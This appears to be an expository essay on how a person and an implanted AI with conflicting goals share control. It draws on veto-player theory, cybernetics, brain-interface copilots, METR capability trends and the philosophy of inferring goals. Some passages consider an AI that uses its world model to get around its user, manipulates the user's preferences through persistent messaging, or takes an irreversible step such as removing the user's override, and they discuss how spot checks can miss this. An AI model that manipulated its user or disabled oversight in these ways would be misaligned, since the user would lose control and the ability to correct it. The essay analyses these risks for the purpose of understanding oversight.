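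In the four-policy example, if a proposal needs a majority that includes voter 1, which gives voter 1 a veto, the group never leaves *z*. If voter 2 has the veto instead, the group moves from *z* to *y* and then to *x*, where it stays because voter 2 blocks *w*. If voter 3 has the veto, the group stops at *y*. In each case the group ends at the veto holder's favourite policy.

P does less well in the hybrid, because M can jump past P's ideal by moving from 0 hours to 8 in a single step. But extra rounds don't help M, since P refuses any day longer than 8 hours. P also can't end up worse off than it was at the original default, which is what happened to the three voters under majority rule.

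The political scientist George Tsebelis built a general theory on this idea in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is anyone who must agree before the status quo can change. Tsebelis looks at the set of options that all veto players would accept in place of the status quo. Adding a veto player never enlarges this set and can shrink it, which leaves a proposer with fewer options.

Suppose the hybrid gains a third component that must also agree, a health monitor whose ideal is 3 hours. With a default of 0, the monitor accepts at most 6 hours, so M's best offer falls from 8 to 6. A monitor with an ideal of 5 hours would accept up to 10, and its veto would make no difference because P's limit of 8 is stricter. Some theorists also model a single mind as a committee of subagents with vetoes.

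### Approving without checking

P may also have a veto but no good reason to use it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to learn what the available projects would yield. If the boss finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate finds out, she approves his recommendation, as long as their interests are close enough that she expects it to be better than no project. The subordinate then has real authority, like the manager who chose the southern factory site.

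A bad default makes this more likely. Suppose P can't tell how a day planned by M will turn out, but expects it to miss P's ideal by the equivalent of 3 hours. The default, an idle day, misses it by 4, so P approves the plan unread. P could regain some real authority by checking more of the plans, within the limits of what a person can monitor. But Aghion and Tirole point out that a subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects.

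### The time a veto needs

A component also needs enough time to refuse. In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues measured how late a person can cancel a simple movement. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, an overview from the same research group, describes the experiment, which concerns the readiness potential, a slow electrical signal over the brain's motor areas that can begin more than a second before a voluntary movement. Benjamin Libet had earlier found that this signal starts several hundred milliseconds before people consciously decide to move. Researchers did not know whether a person could still cancel the movement once the signal had started.

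The experiment was a duel between a person and a computer. Each of the 10 participants had a button on the floor and a light on a screen. Participants won a point for pressing the button while the light was green and lost one for pressing it after the light turned red. In the first stage, the computer turned the light red at random times. The researchers trained a program on the brain recordings from this stage to predict presses. In the next two stages, the program analysed the brain signals live and turned the light red when it predicted that the participant was about to move. Electrodes on the calf recorded when the muscle became active.

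The predictions worked fairly well. Participants pressed the button on green in about two-thirds of trials in the first stage and about one-third later. When they started to move despite a red light, the light had rarely come on more than 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active.

This could have meant that participants cancelled whenever the warning came earlier, or that the program never predicted a press so early. To find out, the researchers left the light green in 40% of the trials in the later stages and silently recorded when the program predicted a press. Many of these predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the movement, so participants had evidently cancelled when the program turned the light red that early. Supporting this, a separate brain signal of movement preparation was present in trials where the program had turned the light red and the participant never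 visibly moved, but not when the light had turned red at random.

The researchers concluded that people can cancel a movement after the readiness potential begins, up to a point of no return about 200 milliseconds before the movement starts. After that they begin to move, though they can sometimes stop before pressing the button. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* also describes partly started movements that people could still halt.

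The figure depends on the method. *Probing for Intentions* cites an earlier estimate by Matsuhashi and Hallett of about 130 milliseconds. The 200 milliseconds also include the time needed to see and react to a red light, so that figure may not apply to someone who has second thoughts without a signal. The experiment also tested only one movement of the foot.

The point of no return probably also varies from one movement to the next, and it may be impossible to tell whether that point has passed. The Berlin group therefore warns against using such predictions to trigger critical actions. If a device acted one second before P's movement, P would lose about 0.8 seconds in which it could have changed its mind.

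In slower decisions, such as how long to work, the outcome can depend on what happens if P doesn't answer in time. If M may go ahead unless P objects, M's plan becomes the default whenever P is asleep or too busy to reply, and the hybrid works 10 hours. If M has to wait for P to agree, the default is still 0 hours, and M can get at most 8.

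## Which component can regulate a feedback loop

P and M may agree on a 4-hour day and still work 6, because a meeting overruns or a colleague sends an urgent request. To keep to the plan, one of them has to notice each disruption and correct for it. A component that is too slow to do this has to leave it to the other. Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, has some results on how much a slow component can still govern.

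### How a feedback loop works

A thermostat is the usual example. Someone sets a target, such as 20 degrees. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and the thermostat subtracts the reading from the target to get the error. At 18 degrees the error is 2, so the thermostat turns the heater on. When the error reaches zero, it turns the heater off. The loop corrects for a cold night or an open window without information about which of them cooled the room.

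An error-controlled regulator of temperature can act only once the temperature has changed. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, contrast this kind of regulation with one that responds to the cause of a disturbance. A cow has both kinds. If its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. Regulation by cause can in principle remove all variation in the outcome, which regulation by error can never do.

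### The variety a regulator needs

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) how many different responses a regulator needs. His law of requisite variety applies when each combination of a disturbance and a response has one definite outcome, and when different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the response stays the same. Under these conditions, even a regulator that sees the disturbance before it responds faces a limit:

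number of distinct outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

Suppose the weather can cool a room by any whole number of degrees from 0 to 15, which makes 16 disturbances. The heater has four settings, which add 0, 4, 8 or 12 degrees. If the regulator always picks the highest setting that doesn't overheat the room, the room ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees too cold. No other choice of settings could produce fewer than these four outcomes. Under any one setting, each disturbance produces a different final temperature, so with four settings, at most four of the 16 disturbances can end at the same temperature.

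The law applies only to the number of outcomes, not to how good they are. A heater whose settings add 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees can also reduce the outcomes to four, but the room will then be 0, 4, 8 or 12 degrees too cold.

The limit is often expressed in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Sixteen equally likely disturbances carry 4 bits and four responses can supply 2, so at least 2 bits of variation remain. Likewise, if disturbances arrive at 1,000 bits per second, a regulator that selects responses at 10 bits per second leaves at least 990 bits per second uncorrected.

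The second condition fails when one response cancels many disturbances. Closing a window, for example, stops both light and strong draughts. If each response can turn up to *k* disturbances into the same outcome, the minimum falls from 16/4 to 16/(4*k*). A regulator with few responses can therefore do well if each one cancels many disturbances.

### Regulators and models

A regulator also has to choose the right response. Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem is about what this requires. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and higher the more the outcomes vary:

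H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here *p(z)* is the probability of outcome *z*. They prove that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy always responds the same way to a given state of the system. Suppose that in the same weather, a heater sometimes brings the room to 20 degrees and sometimes to 21, and that 20 is the more common result overall. Always choosing the setting that gives 20 would lower the entropy, so the best regulator never mixes settings that lead to different temperatures in the same weather. It might still alternate between two settings that give the same temperature, but the simplest regulator uses only one.

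This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. John Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, and that a device that merely copied this state would count as a model of it. He shows that when the regulator has only indirect evidence, the best simple regulator behaves as if it had first worked out how probable each state was, though it need not do so internally.

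The theorem also leaves out the target. Conant and Ashby first define regulation as keeping events within a "good" set, but they replace this criterion with low entropy before the proof. A heater that kept the room at exactly 12 degrees would score as well on that measure as one that kept it at 20.

Wentworth then gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator makes the best possible decisions, receives some information early and some later, and stores as little of the early information as it can. The later information determines which problem it faces, and the possible problems are so varied that any difference in what the regulator knows about the system would matter for at least one of them. It must then store the equivalent of the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the early information. For example, suppose M reads a traffic report in the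 morning and learns at noon where P wants to go. If P always goes to the office, M needs to remember only the best route there. If P might go anywhere, M has to remember how likely each pattern of jams is.

Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reach a similar conclusion from an agent's abilities. They prove that any agent that does nearly as well as possible on a wide enough range of goals with several steps must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. An observer can recover the model by giving the agent different goals and recording what it does. For example, the agent might have to choose between getting stuck in a jam at most *k* times in its next ten bus journeys and getting stuck more than *k* times. An agent that gives a jam a probability of 0.2 on each journey chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is 1 but "at most *k*" when *k*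 is 2. If the probability is 0.4, it switches between 3 and 4 instead.

The original proof assumes that the agent observes the environment's whole state and always acts the same way given the same situation and goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct a world model.

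So if M can achieve almost any goal P gives it, M must be able to predict its environment, which may include P. The same predictions that help M carry out P's wishes would also help M get around them. If the two pool their decisions, influence can move to the better predictor. But these theorems don't determine what M will use its model for.

### Setting a target at 10 bits per second

Setting a target can take much less information than meeting it. P needs about 3.5 bits to choose a whole number of hours from 0 to 10, since there are 11 options. If one of 16 equally likely interruptions arrives every minute, and each needs a different response, then handling the 240 interruptions in a 4-hour day takes 960 bits, at 4 bits each. A slow component could therefore set a goal and leave a fast one to carry it out.

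People seem to be slow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister compared tasks such as typing, movement and memory and estimated that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that this figure measures how quickly a person determines which of a task's possible outcomes will happen. For typing, the rate is the number of characters per second multiplied by the information in each character. English text is so predictable that a character carries only about 1 bit, so a very fast typist who enters 10 characters a second produces about 10 bits per second. By contrast, Zheng and Meister estimated that the senses take in about a billion bits per second.

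The estimate is disputed. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they believe accounts for most of the information a person processes. Speech also exceeds the estimate, at about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* points out that the existing estimates all come from people using their natural bodies, so an implant might allow a higher rate. However, people may not be able to form choices much faster.

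One component can still set a target while another keeps it. At 10 bits per second, P could choose its hours in less than half a second. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection supports this division, since someone who decides to walk to the shop leaves thousands of small balance corrections to faster processes.

Engineers use the same division in shared autonomy, where a person and a machine control a device together. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, describe the person as the leader, who sets objectives, makes the main decisions and monitors the machine without steering every movement. One common method blends the two commands:

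u = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_AI

The machine's weight, α, runs from 0 to 1 and often rises as the machine becomes more confident about what the user wants. But a high α doesn't mean that the machine's goals govern. If M correctly infers that P wants 4 hours and also asks for 4, the result is 4 whatever the weight. If M instead asks for the 10 hours it prefers, a weight of one half gives 7.

The low information rate is more of a problem when P's target isn't a single number. "Plan me a good week" is a short instruction, and M has to fill in what P means by "good". If M gets this wrong, it may regulate perfectly towards a target P never set.

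### AI copilots for brain interfaces

*Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee et al., 2024) tested shared control with three healthy people and a man whose legs were paralysed by a spinal cord injury. Scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity, with much more noise than an implant would. A decoder translated four actions into four directions on a screen. The actions included moving the left hand or, for the paralysed man, trying to move the left leg.

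In the first task, participants had to move a cursor to one of eight targets and hold it there for half a second. The AI copilot received the cursor's position and the velocities from the decoder, but not the brain signals themselves. It estimated which target the person was aiming for and pulled the cursor towards the likely ones. The researchers had trained it on simulated velocities, with rewards for moving towards the correct target.

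With the copilot, the healthy participants hit 2.3 times as many targets per minute and the paralysed participant 4.3 times as many. After the study was published in a journal, Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* put his improvement at almost four times. Participants didn't touch the target significantly sooner, but the median time they then needed to settle on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05. The copilot therefore helped mainly by holding the cursor on the target, while the person chose the target, which takes 3 bits to specify.

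In the second task, participants used a robotic arm to move a block to a particular cross on a table. The copilot located the blocks and crosses with a camera. It picked up a block when the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of it, without inferring which block the person wanted, and put the block down near a cross. The supplement to the published version, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), gives the number of successes.

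| Participants | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Three healthy participants | 25 of 80 | 63 of 80 |

The results for paralysis come from one person. The researchers tested two other people with paraplegia for one day but stopped because the decoder couldn't read their attempted leg movements well enough.

Participants chose the target in these experiments, but only from a list the designers had given the copilot. Someone who wanted to stop the cursor between two targets would have had to work against the copilot's pull. Lee and colleagues say that for tasks without a fixed set of goals, such as free drawing, the person should control the cursor alone. They also warn that more assistance could frustrate users and reduce their autonomy. The researchers could tell when the copilot had inferred the wrong goal because they had assigned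 the goals, but in everyday use only the user would know.

### Checking that the machine keeps to the target

P therefore has to check what M does, and M can now do a great deal on a single instruction. The evaluation organisation METR measures this by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, in METR's original data, the length of tasks that the best models could complete doubled every four months. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses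 the data and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under different assumptions. The horizons themselves are less certain, because systematic errors in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Models do less well where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, although they rated the newest models' attempts as borderline rather than clearly inadequate. Such tasks are also the hardest for P to check. One bit is enough to tell P whether M's program passed a set of tests, but P may have to read M's whole plan for a week to judge whether the week would be good.

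Ashby's law applies to P's corrections too. If M can go wrong in 16 ways that each need a different remedy, and P has time to choose among only four instructions, at least four different results remain. Switching M off is an exception because it has the same effect whatever M was doing, so P can restore the default with a single response. But P can't steer M to a 4-hour day that way, and it still has to notice that something is wrong.

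Spot checks can help with this. Suppose M takes 1,000 actions a day and P checks 20 of them at random. If 100 of the actions depart from P's target, P has an 88% chance of finding at least one. If 10 do, the chance is 18%, and if only one does, it is 2%. This assumes that P recognises a departure when it sees one and that M can't predict which actions P will check.

A slow component can set goals for a fast one if the results are easy to check, or if mistakes are frequent enough to show up in a sample and P can still correct them. Spot checks offer little protection against a single action that can't be undone, such as removing P's override. P could have another machine check every action and summarize the results, but P would then depend on that machine to pursue the right target.

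### Powers's disturbance test

In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), the control theorist William Powers described his test for finding out what a system is regulating. An observer guesses which variable the system controls, pushes that variable, and works out how far it would move if nothing resisted. If it moves that far, the guess was wrong, but if it moves much less or soon returns, something is opposing the push. The observer then looks for the action responsible and checks that the system can sense the variable, since it shouldn't be able to keep the variable steady otherwise.

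The observer could add 3 hours of work to one of the hybrid's days and remove 3 hours from another. If the hybrid drops or adds other tasks until it is back at 4 hours, it is returning to P's target. If it goes back to 10 hours, it is returning to M's.

The day may also return to a value that neither wants. Suppose P pushes the hours towards 4 and M pushes them towards 10, each in proportion to the distance from its own ideal. If P pushes with strength *a* per hour and M with strength *b*, the pushes cancel when

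a(4 − h) + b(10 − h) = 0, so h = (4a + 10b) / (a + b)

If M and P are equally strong, the hybrid returns to 7 hours after a disturbance in either direction. If M pushes five times as hard as P, the hybrid returns to 9. The observer can find each component's target by blocking the other from seeing or changing the hours. The day drifts to 10 hours if P is blocked and to 4 if M is blocked.

A return to 4 hours shows that the hybrid maintains that value, but M may be maintaining it on P's behalf. The observer can check by waiting until P wants a different number of hours. If P comes to want 5 and M starts keeping the day at 5, P is still setting the target. If M keeps returning the day to 4, it has adopted P's old target. But if M had persuaded P to want 10 hours, both would return the day to 10, and the disturbance test could not show where P's new target came from.

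## Inferring a composite's goals from its behaviour

The disturbance test can show that a hybrid keeps its day at 4 hours, but concluding that the hybrid or P wants a 4-hour day requires a further inference. People infer one another's goals from behaviour all the time and are usually right. But the same behaviour can fit several sets of goals, and more observation doesn't always narrow them down.

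### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett named this step the intentional stance. An observer who takes it treats a system as having beliefs and goals, works out what a rational agent with those beliefs and goals would do, and predicts that the system will do it. An observer who takes the physical stance instead predicts the system's behaviour from its construction and the laws of physics.

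Orseau, McGill and Legg discuss three of Dennett's examples in *Agents and Devices* (2018). Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the target" are about equally simple descriptions. For a program that plays the board game go, the mechanical description is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and fits its play.

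Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he answered the charge that this makes goals exist only in the observer's mind. He argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every item. For example, a picture of black stripes with a few dots in the wrong colour can be described as "stripes, except for these dots". That is shorter than a list of all the dots, so the stripes are a real pattern even if nobody has noticed them.

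An earlier essay of his applies this to goals. A listener overhears a woman on the phone with her husband, who is bringing his boss home for dinner. She tells him to pick up some wine. The listener predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian who could calculate the path of every particle would make the same prediction, but would miss that the car would have arrived by another route if the usual road had been closed.

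Dennett accepted that two observers could find different patterns in the same noisy data, one simpler but with more exceptions. They might then ascribe different beliefs to the same person, and even make different predictions, with no deeper fact making either observer right.

### Quine and Davidson on interpretation

W. V. Quine had reached a similar conclusion about language in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". The linguist can make any of these translations fit everything the speakers would ever say by adjusting the translation of other words. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

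Donald Davidson saw the same difficulty in ascribing beliefs and desires, since different combinations of the two can lead to the same choice, as with the commuter who boards a train. His solution was a principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the other person is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world, and works out the rest from there. He thought the remaining choice between interpretations was as harmless as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

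Charitable interpretation works less well when people make systematic mistakes. A smoker who keeps failing to quit may want to smoke, or may want to stop but be bad at acting on that wish.

### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give a three-part mathematical formulation of this problem.

- A policy, π, states what a person does in every situation.
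- A reward function, R, scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it.
- A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It includes all the person's biases and errors.

A planner p and a reward function R fit a person with policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the entire policy, so there is nothing more to learn from watching. Even then, every reward function fits, because for each one there is some planner that turns it into that policy.

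Suppose a commuter takes the bus on dry days and the train on wet ones. The natural interpretation is that the commuter wants a quick journey and expects traffic jams when it rains, but the table shows three other reward functions that also fit this behaviour.

| Situation | Option | Chosen? | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Bus | Yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Dry | Train | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
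| Wet | Bus | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wet | Train | Yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Under reward A, the commuter wants nothing, and the planner follows the policy regardless of rewards. Reward B goes with a perfectly rational planner that always picks the highest-scoring option, so the commuter wants to do what they do. Reward C goes with a planner that always picks the lowest-scoring option, so every choice is a mistake.

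Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude these readings, absurd as they look. They measure the complexity of a reading by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any reading that fits, applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no such reading can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three readings in the table consists of the policy plus a line or two of code, so all three are close to the minimum complexity.

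A further problem is that a sensible reading of behaviour, as a planner p pursuing a reward R, can be reversed. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and the program for the reversed pair is only a couple of minus signs longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a commuter who wants to arrive early from one who wants to arrive late and always plans badly.

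These results assume a programming language in which such basic operations are short. Someone could design a language in which the sensible reading could be written in a single character, but that would assume the answer in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that taking computing time into account doesn't help.

They also conjecture that the sensible reading is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, for example, the amount people would pay for goods changed when they thought about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument for the conjecture is informal, but the result about reversed readings doesn't depend on it.

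An observer therefore has to make assumptions, such as charity, about what people want or how they err. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and infer that people share many of them because people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes.

### Three readings of an 8-hour day

Suppose an observer sees the hybrid work 8 hours every day but doesn't know what P or M wants. At least three readings fit.

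- Tool: P wants 8 hours, and M carries out P's instructions.
- Workaround: P wants 4 hours and M wants 10. The default is 0, so M proposes 8, the longest day P will accept.
- Compromise: the hybrid is one agent whose goal is a weighted average of 4 and 10, with twice as much weight on the 10.

The observer can test these by changing one thing at a time.

| Reading | P wants 1 hour more | M's ideal falls from 10 to 9 | Default rises from 0 to 2 |
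|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 9 hours | No such ideal to change | 8 hours |
| Workaround | 10 hours | 8 hours | 6 hours |
| Compromise | 8 hours 20 minutes | 7 hours 20 minutes | 8 hours |

Changing P's preferences lets us tell all three readings apart. This uses the explanation test as an experiment, and here the size of the change matters as well as its direction.

Some ties survive these experiments. In the feedback model, if M pushes twice as hard as P, the day settles where

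(4 − h) + 2(10 − h) = 0, so h = 8

But a single agent minimising (h − 4)² + 2(h − 10)² would also choose 8. If P's or M's ideal changes, both descriptions still predict the same day. The observer could block M and see the day drift to 4 hours, which suggests two components. Someone who prefers the single-agent reading can reply that blocking M damaged the agent and left a different one in its place.

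The experiments also assume that the observer can tell when P wants an hour more. P may say so, or may turn down fewer long days, but the observer has to interpret that behaviour too, because P also has a planner and a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann consider cases in which an AI has changed a person's behaviour, by anything from manipulative advertising to brain surgery. If P starts accepting 10-hour days after a month of messages from M, P may now want 10 hours, or may still want 4 and have lost the ability to act on it. Everything P did before and after fits both explanations.

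Looking inside a system can show which goal it is pursuing when its behaviour fits more than one. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob is betting as if his is even stronger. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a program, her code could show whether she estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called when those chances were high or low.

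Even then, someone reading the code has to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning. An engineer may be able to confirm this for parts of M, but nobody can yet do it for P's brain in comparable detail.

### Agents and devices

Computer scientists have proposed several formal tests for whether a system is pursuing a goal. Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's two stances into competing hypotheses. A "device" responds to each input according to a fixed rule, while an "agent" has a goal and mostly takes the best available action towards it. An observer who starts with even odds uses Bayes' rule to update them:

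P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

One test of this method used a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons as possible goals. When the triangle ran in circles or turned at each wall, the device hypothesis fit its behaviour much better. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypothesis predicted its moves about 940 times better. The agent hypothesis also fit better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36.

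The most relevant case for composites is a triangle that heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. The triangle looks like a device if the observer considers only agents with one fixed goal, but like an agent if the observer also considers agents that occasionally switch goals. A hybrid in which P and M take turns to decide could produce the same kind of path. The observer might classify it as a device or as one changeable agent, but never as two agents, because that isn't among the hypotheses considered.

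### Changing how the world responds

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, rely on experiments. They define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe is perfectly shaped for stopping water, but it is not an agent by this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

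In the paper's main example, a mouse on an icy floor can go left or right. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse learns to go left, the mouse is adapting to where the cheese is. The experimenter can then test whether the mouse also values its position for its own sake by making its chance of getting cheese the same wherever it ends up. If the mouse stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.

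Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on where the observer draws its boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat won't adapt, so it isn't an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about a trained AI system that has stopped learning. Today's AI agents can meet the definition more directly, since many will try another approach when they read that the first one has failed.

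Two of Kenton and colleagues' examples concern composites. Some AI systems consist of a critic, which predicts the reward from each action, and an actor, which picks the action the critic rates highest. If a model of the system includes both parts, the method finds two agents, one pursuing accurate predictions and the other pursuing high ratings. If a coarser model leaves out the critic, the method finds one agent pursuing reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate.

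In the other example, a robot helps a person and shares the person's goal, but has to learn that goal from the person's actions. The method groups decisions by the goal they serve, so it assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error to fix. It is certainly wrong as a count of components, since the person and the robot have separate bodies and know different things. If P and M shared a goal completely, this method would treat them as one agent with or without an implant.

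### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much a proposed goal helps to predict behaviour. They take a model of an agent that pursues the goal with some degree of competence, choose the degree that fits best, and compare its predictions with random guessing:

score = average log-probability under the goal model − average log-probability under random guessing

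Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

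A mouse that ran away from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues designed the measure this way because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They note that one could add a minus sign to the score when behaviour does worse than chance.

The sign is essential in a hybrid. Suppose the only options are 4 and 10 hours, and the hybrid works 4 hours on 80% of days. Any change that brings P closer to its ideal takes M equally far from its own, so without the sign the hybrid scores 0.19 for both goals. Adding the sign changes M's score to −0.19. But this assumes that behaviour tends to serve goals rather than frustrate them, and Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer must bring assumptions of this kind.

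The score also depends on which variables the observer chooses. Any system that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, just as reward B did for the commuter. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring goals about outcomes instead of actions, but a system may pursue an outcome that the observer didn't think to include. They therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not proof that there is none.

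### Whether any measure is objective

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that such scores describe how well a model fits a system and reveal no objective property of the system. One reason they give is that a goal can always be described more specifically. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. An experimenter can offer it different food to help tell these goals apart, but each result leaves finer distinctions open.

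In the other main example, two mice are in a grid with cheese at one end. Each can smell the cheese and observe the other's choices. If both mice benefit no matter which one finds the cheese, neither needs to outwit the other. If they compete, each mouse's best move depends on the other's strategy. A mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to judge whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

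An observer has the same difficulty, and the score for a single agent doesn't allow for it. Methods from game theory do, but the observer must assume beforehand whether the mice are cooperating, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Similarly, if P accepts a long day, it may like the plan or may be trying to keep M from proposing something worse.

The two-mice example shows that goals can be very hard to work out when agents respond to each other. It doesn't show that there is no fact about what each mouse wants, since a difficult calculation can still have a definite answer. The argument about specificity supports the conclusion more strongly.

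Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system will settle what its goals are. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, but acknowledge that the program may have been unsuited to the job.

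McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove a more general result in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They combine beliefs and a goal in a single description, which consists of an imagined environment and an event that counts as success. A description fits a system if the system's behaviour gives the best chance of success in that environment. They prove that every system has at least one description that fits it. For example, if a description makes success equally likely whatever the system does, it fits every system, because any behaviour is optimal.

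McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic system, including a stone, has some description that fits its behaviour and no other behaviour, so having such a description does not distinguish real agents. The observer need only suppose that the system believes it must act exactly as it does or lose all chance of success. In their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. Orseau and colleagues can separate them only because they start with a limited list of goals or a preference for simple ones.

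Even a sensible description can mislead about beliefs. Suppose someone posts a letter that has a 90% chance of arriving. If it has arrived, a second letter would arrive too, but if it hasn't, only a phone call will work. Someone who needs the message to get through at least once should phone, just as they would if they were certain the first letter was lost. An observer might wrongly conclude that the sender believes the letter was lost.

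One reply is that claims about goals only have to be useful relative to a model. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. Being relative to a model doesn't make a claim arbitrary. A train's speed depends on what one measures it against, but it has a definite value once that is chosen. Likewise, once an observer has chosen the variables, the tool, workaround and compromise readings imply different predictions about what happens when P wants another hour, and at most one of them is right.

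This reply works for prediction but fails when two readings predict the same behaviour and call for different actions. Both readings of the commuter predict the commuter's choices perfectly, but an assistant that believes the commuter wants to arrive early will book the fastest route, while one that accepts the reversed reading will book the slowest. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if an assistant can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its loss under some of them is at least half the largest possible loss.

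The assumptions people share about each other can rule out the reversed reading of P's behaviour, since hardly anyone plans to fail at everything. People formed those assumptions by dealing with other people, and they may not hold for M. M's developers know what they trained it to do, which is useful evidence, but training can leave a system with goals they didn't intend.

The best reading of the hybrid as a whole depends on what the observer needs to know. Someone who only wants to forecast its hours can treat it as one agent that wants 8. Someone deciding whether to disconnect M needs to treat it as two components, because only that reading predicts that P would go back to 4 without M.

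## Whether a group can hold goals its members lack

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that courts, companies and other organised groups can be agents in their own right, and that treating them as agents is more than a convenient way to forecast their behaviour. They also argue that such a group can hold a view that none of its members holds.

### Three meanings of "the group wants"

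List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, distinguishes aggregate, common and corporate attitudes.

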